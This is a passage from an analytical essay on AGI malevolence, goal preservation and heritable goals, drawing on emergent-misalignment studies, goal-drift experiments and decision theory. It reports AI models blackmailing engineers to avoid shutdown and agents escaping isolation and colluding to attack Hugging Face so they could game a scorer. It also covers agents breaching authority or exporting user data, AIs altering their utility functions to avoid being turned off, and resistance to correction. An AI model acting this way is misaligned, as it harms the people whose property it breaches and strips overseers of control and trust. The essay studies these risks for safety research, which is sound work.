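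Yudkowsky considers a patch in which the programmers add a second function, W, that ranks one pointless event below everything else: the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the sign flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The patch fails because the AGI, while its sign was still correct, would work out that such papers are likely to appear only because W refers to them. The best way to prevent them would be to leave W out of its successor, so its descendants would inherit V without the protection. An AGI can thus remove a safeguard while doing what its goals require, so a safe design may not preserve itself. Yudkowsky suggests that W might survive if it referred to something that would happen now and then anyway, provided that the AGI gave W only a little weight.

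He prefers a deeper solution, in which the first AGIs never represent human values completely, and especially not the parts about fates worse than death. Such an AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. If people trained it on labelled examples, they would give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". If the sign of its goal were reversed, it could still kill everyone, but it couldn't pick out the futures that people fear more than death.

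Yudkowsky accepts that this principle offers no protection against extinction. He thinks any machine powerful enough to save the world is one simple error away from destroying it, and that engineers can only try to prevent the error, as they do with a calculator that is one minus sign away from answering 17 + 17 with −34. The principle also conflicts with the demanding sense of premise 1, because a machine has to know a lot about what hurts people to give them the weight they ought to have. Loosemore wanted to tie a machine's concern for people to everything it knows about them, but Yudkowsky would keep much of that knowledge out of an early AGI.

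Today's language models contain no explicit V whose sign an error could reverse. But developers pretrain them on human writing, including a great deal about cruelty, so an AGI built this way cannot have the separation that Yudkowsky wanted. Experiments since 2025 have tested how easily such models begin to express cruelty.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained a security hole. None of the examples expressed hostility to people, yet the fine-tuned model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying it was willing to kill humans or wanted to take over the world. This is the standard example of emergent misalignment.

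The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. So even after this training, most of the model's answers were not hostile.

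A control model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on programming exercises alone does not explain the misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the broad misalignment also disappears when the user's message in each training example openly asks for insecure code. The answers are essentially the same as before, but they now come from someone who follows instructions rather than someone who sabotages a customer's program. The model seems to learn from what the examples imply about the character of whoever is answering.

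Emergent misalignment also differs from a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while its answers to open-ended questions become more hostile. These refusals show that fine-tuning has not simply switched off the model's safety training.

Schreiber and Goldstein asked DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code answered that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg before shooting them.

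In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that the effect also occurs outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All eight datasets made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch by reading through the data, had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

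### Characters learned from human text

Wang and colleagues then examined the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a much larger set of *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many have a meaning that people can recognise. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, the researchers picked out 1,000 that had become more active in the misaligned models. To find out which of them controlled the behaviour, they strengthened these features in ordinary GPT-4o and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models.

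Wang and colleagues ended up with ten features. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text and on jailbreaks that use role-play. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction.

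Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them malicious. Malicious characters are more likely than helpful ones to hand over sabotaged code, so when training rewards such code, strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to improve the fit. This also strengthens the character's other habits. A reinforcement learning experiment further supported this idea. The team rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers in a narrow field. The only feedback on each answer was a score, which could hardly describe a malicious character, but this model too became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

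Later work traces these characters to their source. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open-weight models, which anyone can download. By strengthening single features, they got well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the passages most closely connected with those features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) checks cause and effect by extracting the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the persona cannot be a by-product of the resulting misalignment.

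Marks and colleagues at Anthropic generalise this into a theory. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example changes the model's picture of the Assistant's character. The theory also covers cases unrelated to malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training had encouraged this goal. It probably came from the many retellings of Bostrom's thought experiment.

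Fiction about AI may therefore influence how AI systems behave. Most of the role models it offers them are murderous robots like HAL 9000 and the Terminator (Time, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did appalling things in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The company now believes that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of tests. Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never do, and that training on stories about AIs behaving admirably was part of the remedy. This fits the results of Tice and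 colleagues, but Anthropic is describing its own models in its own tests.

How reassuring this is depends on whether anything besides the Assistant character has aims. Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views. On one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no purposes of its own, so if the Assistant is good, the system is safe. On the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons we can't understand. In that case, the Assistant's kindness would tell us little about how the system would behave once it no longer needed to play the part. They leave the question open and think the answer might change as models develop. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, told Time that he agrees with the basic framework but worries that it is too centred on humans, since a language model can also play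 mythical and non-human roles.

### How robust and how lasting is the effect?

Replications in 2026 produced mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models twice each, with different random seeds. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and three more became misaligned once. Misalignment appeared late, after the affected models had almost finished learning to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided it completely, with a loss of less than 10 per cent of the skill. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

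That helps premise 1, because it turns a mysterious danger into one a careful developer can test for. But they also found that larger models were more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67) and that only models with more than 200 billion weights showed the effect consistently, so the problem might be worse in an AGI. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, although Schreiber and Goldstein warn that this may just reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

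It is also unclear whether newer models are less susceptible to misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds that their susceptibility varies greatly. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but the others showed no consistent trend. Some apparent misalignment may also be a loss of ability, since a model that has become worse at answering questions can score low on conduct even if its disposition hasn't changed.

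Reversing the effect seems easy. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code instead. After 35 steps of four examples each, about 120 examples by their count, almost all the misaligned answers had disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, though the advice was unrelated to insecure code. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

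*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests caution about such quick repairs. In its experiments, too, a handful of good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They suggest that the behaviour may partly reflect superficial features of the data rather than a stable change inside the model.

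A malevolent AGI like those in the films would have to be much more stable than these models. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation describes a system that protects its aims from change, whereas these models pick up a hostile character from a few thousand examples and can lose it after a hundred or so. They mostly answered questions, and nobody observed them making a plan to harm people and sticking to it through obstacles. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), AI models seem to separate good from bad at some level but don't seem to prefer either. The experiments are strong evidence that language models learn hostile characters from human writing and that people can evoke them by accident, but weak evidence that such a character would become the lasting aim of a capable agent.

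In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used a more realistic kind of bad training. They rewarded a model for cheating on real programming problems, which can easily happen when an automatic test is faulty. The model showed no misalignment on their main test, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage attempts to supervise it.

### An attack without malice

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Staff of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed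 to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were seeking passing scores, though without it the attack might look like the start of a machine uprising. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass anyway. METR judged this to be the main reason for the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they expected it to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. The investigator Ryan Greenblatt, in a summary published the next day (2026), adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. As far as METR could tell, the check that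 worried the agents most didn't exist.

The harm here came from indifference. The agents wanted a good mark and gave too little weight to the people whose property stood in the way. The investigation relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and it did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It therefore cannot show that the agents were incapable of malice, but it does show that a large, coordinated and deliberate attack can happen without malice.

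The incident also bears on Agar and Simon's hope that well-behaved machines will restrain the occasional rogue. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Most of the activity came from a single internal model. Greenblatt estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 per cent. Hundreds of copies of one model share its weaknesses, and here the agents' readiness to help their peers, which sounds like a virtue, spread the misconduct.

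### People who want a hostile machine

Someone might also build a hostile system on purpose. Loosemore's comparison with the third arm gives no reassurance in this case, because a designer would assemble the organised structure that random damage almost never produces.

A sane person could have reasons to design a malevolent machine. Armed forces have an obvious use for machines that aim to kill enemy soldiers, and such machines would count as malevolent. An extortionist might build a machine to carry out a terrible threat, and would want it to be as hard to stop as possible. A machine that has the harmful aim itself may continue after its maker dies or changes his mind, whereas in ordinary misuse the machine only follows harmful orders, and changing the orders would end the harm. If premises 2 and 3 are true, the machine would also protect its aim and pass it on to its successors.

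Research on personas suggests that a few thousand examples can bring out a hostile character in a model that its developers carefully trained to be good. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison the data used to fine-tune a model, for example through the services that developers offer to customers. Incorrect advice that looks innocuous might get past filters designed to catch malicious material. In their tests, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was subtly wrong. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model doesn't need to hide the data from its developer. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence that misalignment can pass from one model to another that learns from it.

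The later steps are harder. Anyone who wants to turn a model that talks like a villain into an agent that pursues harm competently for years faces the same problem as the designers in premise 1, because nobody knows how to give a learning system any precise and lasting aim. But a destructive machine is easier to build in one respect. It can succeed in many ways, and its maker may not care about side effects, while a benevolent machine has to get many things right at once.

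The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate has focused too much on machines that escape control. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power artificial superintelligence would give people and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and mistakenly conclude that there is no existential risk. He also believes that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, better methods for giving machines the aims we choose could help people who choose bad ones. The builders of the first AGIs cannot prevent this through their own design alone. They would have to rely on few independent developers being able to build an AGI, or on their own machines being able to stop the others.

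## Would an AGI want to keep the goals it was given?

The machine in premise 2 can foresee the effects of a change to its goals and can accept or refuse it, unlike the language models that so easily took on a hostile character. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) extended Bostrom's 2003 argument about friendly machines to goals in general, arguing that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

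### The case for goal preservation

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, argues that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, including changes to its own software once it is powerful enough. An improvement to its learning will help it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to make one. A change that subtly alters its goal will do damage for just as long, as judged by its current goal. Omohundro's example is a machine that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The machine then works against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. A system that foresees this will study itself closely before it changes anything.

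In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom calls the tendency to preserve one's goals *goal-content integrity* and confines it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Agents will routinely revise their subgoals as they learn. He also thinks that, for software, keeping the goal matters more than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy keeps pursuing the same goal.

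Suppose an AGI has the single goal of saving lives and expects to save 10,000 over the next decade. Someone offers to change its goal to making paperclips. After the change it would make five billion paperclips and save about 200 lives by accident. The AGI compares 10,000 lives with 200 and declines. It gives the paperclips no weight because it doesn't yet care about them. It would approve of the change afterward, but it has to decide beforehand.

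The same arithmetic shows that this isn't a guarantee. The AGI protects its goal in order to save lives, so it will risk the goal when doing so is expected to save more. Suppose an upgrade would let it save 12,000 lives, with a 1 per cent risk of accidentally replacing its goal with the paperclip goal. The expected number of lives saved is 0.99 × 12,000 + 0.01 × 200 = 11,882, so it accepts. If it can't make the upgrade safer, it should accept any risk below about 17 per cent.

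Omohundro's argument also covers machines without an explicit utility function. He expected the goals of early systems to be implicit in complicated algorithms. But he argued that a system that can model its own future will realise that later versions will also modify themselves, so it should make its present goals clear to them. It will also want to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy.

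Making conflicting motives consistent is harder to reconcile with goal preservation than Omohundro allows, because the machine must decide which motives give way, and its present motives disagree about that. Loosemore's machine, with its thousands of weak constraints, would face this problem on a large scale. Bostrom's machine with a single top goal wouldn't face it, but nobody knows how to train one.

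### A theorem and its conditions

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically and looked for where it fails. Their agent follows a *policy*, a rule that picks its next action based on everything that has happened so far. At each step, it chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step, which can be almost any policy. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1, so utility *n* steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as utility now.

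They compare three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but overlooks the effect of self-modification on its later choices.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and foresees that its modified self will act differently.

A generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface might find a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. A hedonistic agent would set its utility to the maximum for every situation and stop caring about chess. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and people might struggle to stop it. An ignorant agent would see no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it might wreck its own programming by accident. A realistic agent would leave its utility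 function as it is, because a future self with a permanent perfect score would win fewer games.

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Write *h* for the history so far and Q₁(*h*, *a*) for the future utility that the agent can expect from action *a*, measured by its original utility function. Let π₁ be the policy it starts with and πₜ the policy it has adopted by step *t*. If π₁ is optimal, then at every step, whatever the agent has observed,

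Q₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)).

The agent may rewrite itself any number of times, but its new policy always serves the original goal as well as the old one would have. The proof shows that if a new policy would act badly after some possible observation, keeping the old one has a higher expected value, so an agent that chooses perfectly will reject the new one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. Everitt and colleagues' version also covers agents that break ties at random.

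So premise 2 has a sound basis for a machine that foresees the effects of changing itself, judges the future by its present utility function and never makes a suboptimal choice. The theorem also assumes that the record of past modifications doesn't itself affect the agent's utility or beliefs. Everitt and colleagues call part of their result "nearly tautological", but the conditions matter because designers who neglect them may build an agent that discards its benign goal. Like Bostrom's argument, the theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses. It also doesn't rule out an agent that keeps its utility function but tampers with the information that goes into it, for instance by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

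### When changing goals pays

Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- It may want to show others that it is trustworthy, for example by adopting the keeping of promises as a goal in itself.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

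The last reason is similar to why Yudkowsky's safeguard against a reversed sign failed. In both cases, the AGI would discard part of its utility function as useless.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) analyze the cases that involve other agents. In one example, the programmers of a paperclip maker are considering turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once they no longer threatened it. So it instead changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes. The change is worth making by its old utility function, because a machine that gives half its effort to paperclips makes more of them than one that has been turned off.

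An agent should change its utility function only if it expects the change to bring better results by the standards of its old one. Just behaving as if it had changed may not be enough because, according to Miller and colleagues, other agents may respond to the utility function itself and not only to behaviour. A real change will therefore usually make sense only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

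The worrying case here is one that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. An agent may deter attackers by adding a term to its utility function that values revenge, even when revenge would greatly harm the agent itself, and letting the attackers see the change. A benign AGI could decide to do this to protect people. Harming its attackers would then be one of its aims, which would make it malevolent in the strict sense, even though it adopted that aim by faithfully serving a good goal. It would probably limit the new aim, since an AGI that cares about people has to consider the harm that would follow if the threat failed. But the example shows that goal preservation doesn't rule out malevolence, even in principle.

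How often such cases arise depends on how much competition the AGI faces. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI far more powerful than everyone else to leave its utility function alone. They think an AGI with a few strong neighbours will probably make some changes, and one living among many equals on the edge of survival may abandon nearly all of its original goals for ones that help it survive. This links premise 2 to premise 4, because the arrival of rival lineages would also give the original one reasons to change its goals. Miller and colleagues support these predictions with reasoning and stories, but offer no formal model of how strong the pressure would be.

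### When a goal no longer fits the world

A goal has to refer to something, and an agent that learns a great deal may find that its picture of the world no longer contains the thing its goal refers to. Peter de Blanc named this an *ontological crisis* in 2011. (An *ontology*, in this sense, is the set of things and categories that an agent uses to describe the world.)

Suppose an AGI's goal is to protect people, and it assumes each person has one body and one continuous life. Later it learns how to copy minds into computers. Its goal now has two possible readings, which give the same results in every case its designers considered. If the AGI counts every copy as a person, it might fill the planet with computers running copies. If it counts identical copies as one person, it can delete all but one and, by that count, harm nobody.

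Bostrom mentions the problem only in a footnote, where he writes that an agent may rewrite its goal to carry it over into its new ontology. Comparing this to translation makes the problem look easier than it is, because if several translations fit the old goal equally well, an agent's desire to preserve that goal doesn't tell it which to choose. A bad choice would most likely lead to indifferent harm, since the new goal could leave people out altogether. The more an AGI learns beyond what its designers knew, the more often it will have to make such choices.

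### Agents that sometimes choose badly

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what remains of Everitt and colleagues' theorem if the agent is only nearly perfect. They studied an agent whose choices may each be worth up to ε (epsilon) less than the best available. After *t* steps, such an agent may lose as much as

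min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ))

of the future utility it could still have obtained. Here 1/(1−γ) is the most utility any agent can obtain, so the second term means the loss of everything.

The possible loss grows over time because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step *t* counts today as only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an agent with a tolerance of ε may adopt a policy that will lose ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*. If γ = 0.99, the most the agent can obtain is 100. With ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and it reaches 100 a little after step 900. By then the agent may be doing nothing for its original goal, even though it has made no large mistake by its own discounted measure.

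Three other imperfections don't make an agent's losses grow over time if it optimises perfectly: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and a discount factor that makes it too impatient. The losses don't grow because the agent won't turn itself into something it considers worse, but they can still be large. With γ = 0.99, beliefs that are off by 1 per cent at each step give an upper bound on the loss of 99.5 out of 100, and Tětek and colleagues show that the true worst case is at least half of that.

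These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human operator corrects it. They also cap the size of each error, whereas a real agent's errors might tend to cancel out. An agent that discounts the future less would deteriorate more slowly. Even so, the theorem for perfect agents doesn't apply to nearly perfect ones, so calling goal loss vanishingly improbable requires a separate argument about how a real agent's errors behave.

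Goertzel offered a more hopeful argument in 2020. He considered an AGI whose goal is both to do something highly beneficial and to improve the goal itself in keeping with its original spirit. This produces a sequence of revised goals, in which small errors might compound. Goertzel suggested that the sequence may still converge, as the stages of a *Koch snowflake* do. The snowflake starts as a triangle, and each round adds a smaller triangle to the middle of every edge. The first few shapes look quite different from one another, but by the hundredth round the change is imperceptible.

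If goals behave like this, a very advanced mind that has improved itself many times could expect its goals to stay roughly fixed. An early AGI with human-like goals would still be in the first few rounds of self-improvement, where the changes are large, and Goertzel knew of no reason to think that its goals wouldn't drift radically. Even if his argument is right, people might not recognise or welcome the goals the AGI eventually settles on.

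It is also only a sketch. Goertzel proposed a way to measure the distance between two goals and thought it plausible that the sequence converges under that measure, but he didn't prove it. Whether a sequence converges can depend on the measure. A Koch snowflake, for example, is made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the edges of a triangle. Its area approaches 1.6 times that of the original triangle, but its perimeter grows by a third in each round, without limit. An AGI's goals could likewise converge in most respects but keep changing in one that matters to people.

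### Do language models keep their goals?

Today's models have no explicit utility function to preserve, but researchers can measure whether they stick to a goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They used the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a model's working record, to tell each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. No stock was good for both. The models then received news stories and client emails that pressed them towards the other goal without directly ordering them to pursue it. The drift score is how far this pressure reduces the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its assigned goal, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

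When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. In a harder test, the researchers told the models to pursue profits for a while as a means to cutting emissions later. Three of the four drifted substantially when they were due to switch back, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost always returned to its goal, even after more than 90,000 tokens. Models seem to drift mainly because they continue whatever pattern they find in their own record, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Drift increased when the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with random text.

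Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had been mismanaging for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, although they had been steady on their own. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the stock-trading tests.

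Menon and colleagues also changed a model's instructions from profits to emissions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason in writing consistently kept pursuing profits. Qwen3-235B also picked up another model's drift, so the simplest explanation is that it imitates the behaviour in front of it rather than preserving a goal. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had failed to notice the new instructions or had ignored them on purpose. A machine that keeps its goal out of habit gives premise 2 little support, because it would act differently if it were shown a different record of behaviour.

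There is better evidence that values from training have some influence on how a model behaves. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. They ran each version ten times. When the rule put speed above security, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of the ten runs at first, but in all ten by the ninth task. When the rule put security first, the model drifted little. Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned rules that went against privacy or security in some of the tests, though it rarely broke a rule without pressure from the comments.

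That asymmetry is closer to what Omohundro described, since the model's own values override a conflicting instruction. The values were good, but they made the agents disobey legitimate orders, and an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security problem. Models also don't all have the same values. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure and exported users' records without anonymizing them.

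More capable agents are not always better at staying within limits. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on tasks that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks but crossed a boundary in 43 to 61 per cent of cases. Llama models completed 27 to 63 per cent and crossed a boundary in fewer than 18 per cent. The models differ in many ways besides ability, so the comparison doesn't show that ability is the cause. An agent can also overstep its authority without changing its goal.

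These experiments are artificial. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) criticises two of the earlier studies for relying on deliberate pressure and a forced choice between two goals. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still have no accepted criterion for deciding whether an agent has kept its goal. The tests also mostly concern goals typed into the instructions, whereas premise 2 is about motives that come from how the machine was built. There is some evidence about such motives too. Arike and colleagues note that models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

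### Permanence and correction

An AGI that protects its goals will also protect any mistakes in them, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does. If the designers of the life-saving AGI forgot to make it respect patients' refusal of treatment, it has a reason to resist correction, because the change would reduce the number of lives it saves. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent will resist any attempt to repair a utility function that its designers specified wrongly.

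AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it. Menon and colleagues point out that agents which resist drift may be less corrigible, and that losing track of goals currently limits how long a model could keep up a deception. The weakness that the drift experiments measure therefore also offers some protection. The designers of the first AGIs would like them to be easy to correct until their goals are right and impossible to corrupt afterwards. But the AGI gets no signal when its goals become right, and its designers may misjudge when that happens.

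Designers could try to make correction part of an AGI's goal by building it to want whatever they turn out to want. If learning replaces the AGI's utility function, a realistic agent will prefer its current one and may rewrite itself to stop learning. If the utility function stays fixed and learning changes only the AGI's beliefs about what the designers want, it has a reason to keep listening to them. By preserving its goal, the AGI would then also preserve its openness to correction, which is close to what Yudkowsky hoped for in 2001.

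Under this solution, the AGI's account of whose wishes count and what counts as expressing them is still permanent. If that account is wrong, the AGI will defend the error against the people who could have pointed it out. If it is right but names a small group of people, anyone who takes control of that group will also control the AGI.

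## Can an AGI make sure that a more capable successor shares its goals?

An AGI that wants to preserve its goals has the same reason to want successors that share them. Premise 3 also requires the AGI to succeed in building such successors. Human developers want their systems to share their aims too, but they cannot yet guarantee it. The premise depends on a purpose that a system can pass on to the more capable systems it builds, which might be called *heritable purpose*.

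*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts research on delegating tasks to AI systems into comprehension, instruction and control. Roughly, people need to understand the system, tell it what they want, and be able to correct it or shut it down. An AGI that builds a successor needs to do the same three things with that successor. The AGI may be better than people at all three, but its successor will also be harder to understand and stop than the AGI itself is.

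### Delegating to a more intelligent agent

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this problem *robust delegation*. In one sense the parent has all the power, because it decides exactly what successor to make, but in another sense the successor does, because it is much more intelligent. They compare the parent's position to that of a king choosing an heir, or a founder who wants an organisation to keep its purpose after he has gone. They see no deep difference between building a separate successor and growing into a more capable version of oneself.

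An AGI may not be able to write down the goals it wants its successor to share. If it were built like today's models, its goals would be spread over billions of weights. It could copy the weights exactly, but the copy would be no more capable than the original. To build a more capable successor, it would have to change the weights or start again with a new network, and it would then need to know which features of the old network made it care about people.

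The parent also can't check the successor's decisions in advance. If it could work out everything the successor would do, it wouldn't need the successor. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone driving to an unfamiliar city, who plans the route but trusts their later self with the details. Trusting a more capable agent to pursue your goals, without being able to predict exactly what it will do, is called *Vingean reflection*.

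Even a successor that wants to be faithful has the problem of interpreting its parent's goals. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler's picture of the world may make no sense, and the adult can get the toddler to seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. A successor that knows far more than its parent will often face an ontological crisis, where the parent's concepts don't match its own and the parent's goals can be read in several ways. Nobody has yet defined precisely what it would mean for such a successor to be faithful.

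An AGI could build many candidates and test them. Suppose it builds 1,000, of which 10 share its goals, and its test passes all 10 and 1 per cent of the others. About 20 candidates will pass, and about half of them won't share its goals, even though the test is right 99 per cent of the time. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this kind of failure under *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what you care about once you select for it. The worst case is a candidate that understands the test and behaves well until it is over. A search for a better successor makes such candidates more likely to turn up, because the search is wide and the candidates are capable.

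An AGI's successor may also fail to inherit its safe way of making decisions. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the *quantilizer*, a machine whose designers give it a range of actions they trust, such as those a sensible person might take. It ranks these actions by its own estimate of their value and picks at random from the top fraction *f* instead of choosing the best. If its estimates are off by at most *c* on average over the trusted range, it will overestimate its chosen action by at most *c*/*f* on average. With *c* = 0.001 and *f* = 1 per cent, that limit is 0.1. This protects people against extreme plans that only look good. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build its successor as a quantilizer, so the protection may last only one generation.

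### The Löbian obstacle

Mathematical proof would be the most reliable way for an AGI to establish that its successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this approach in 2013 and found a problem now known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

Imagine an AGI that acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a formal theory T (a set of axioms and rules of inference). It wants to build a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. It can't predict which proofs the successor will find, so it has to trust them all in advance. For every action *a*, it must prove in T:

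If T proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

This looks harmless, since anyone who uses T presumably believes what T proves. But Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, makes it disastrous. Write □P for "T proves P". According to the theorem,

□(□P → P) → □P.

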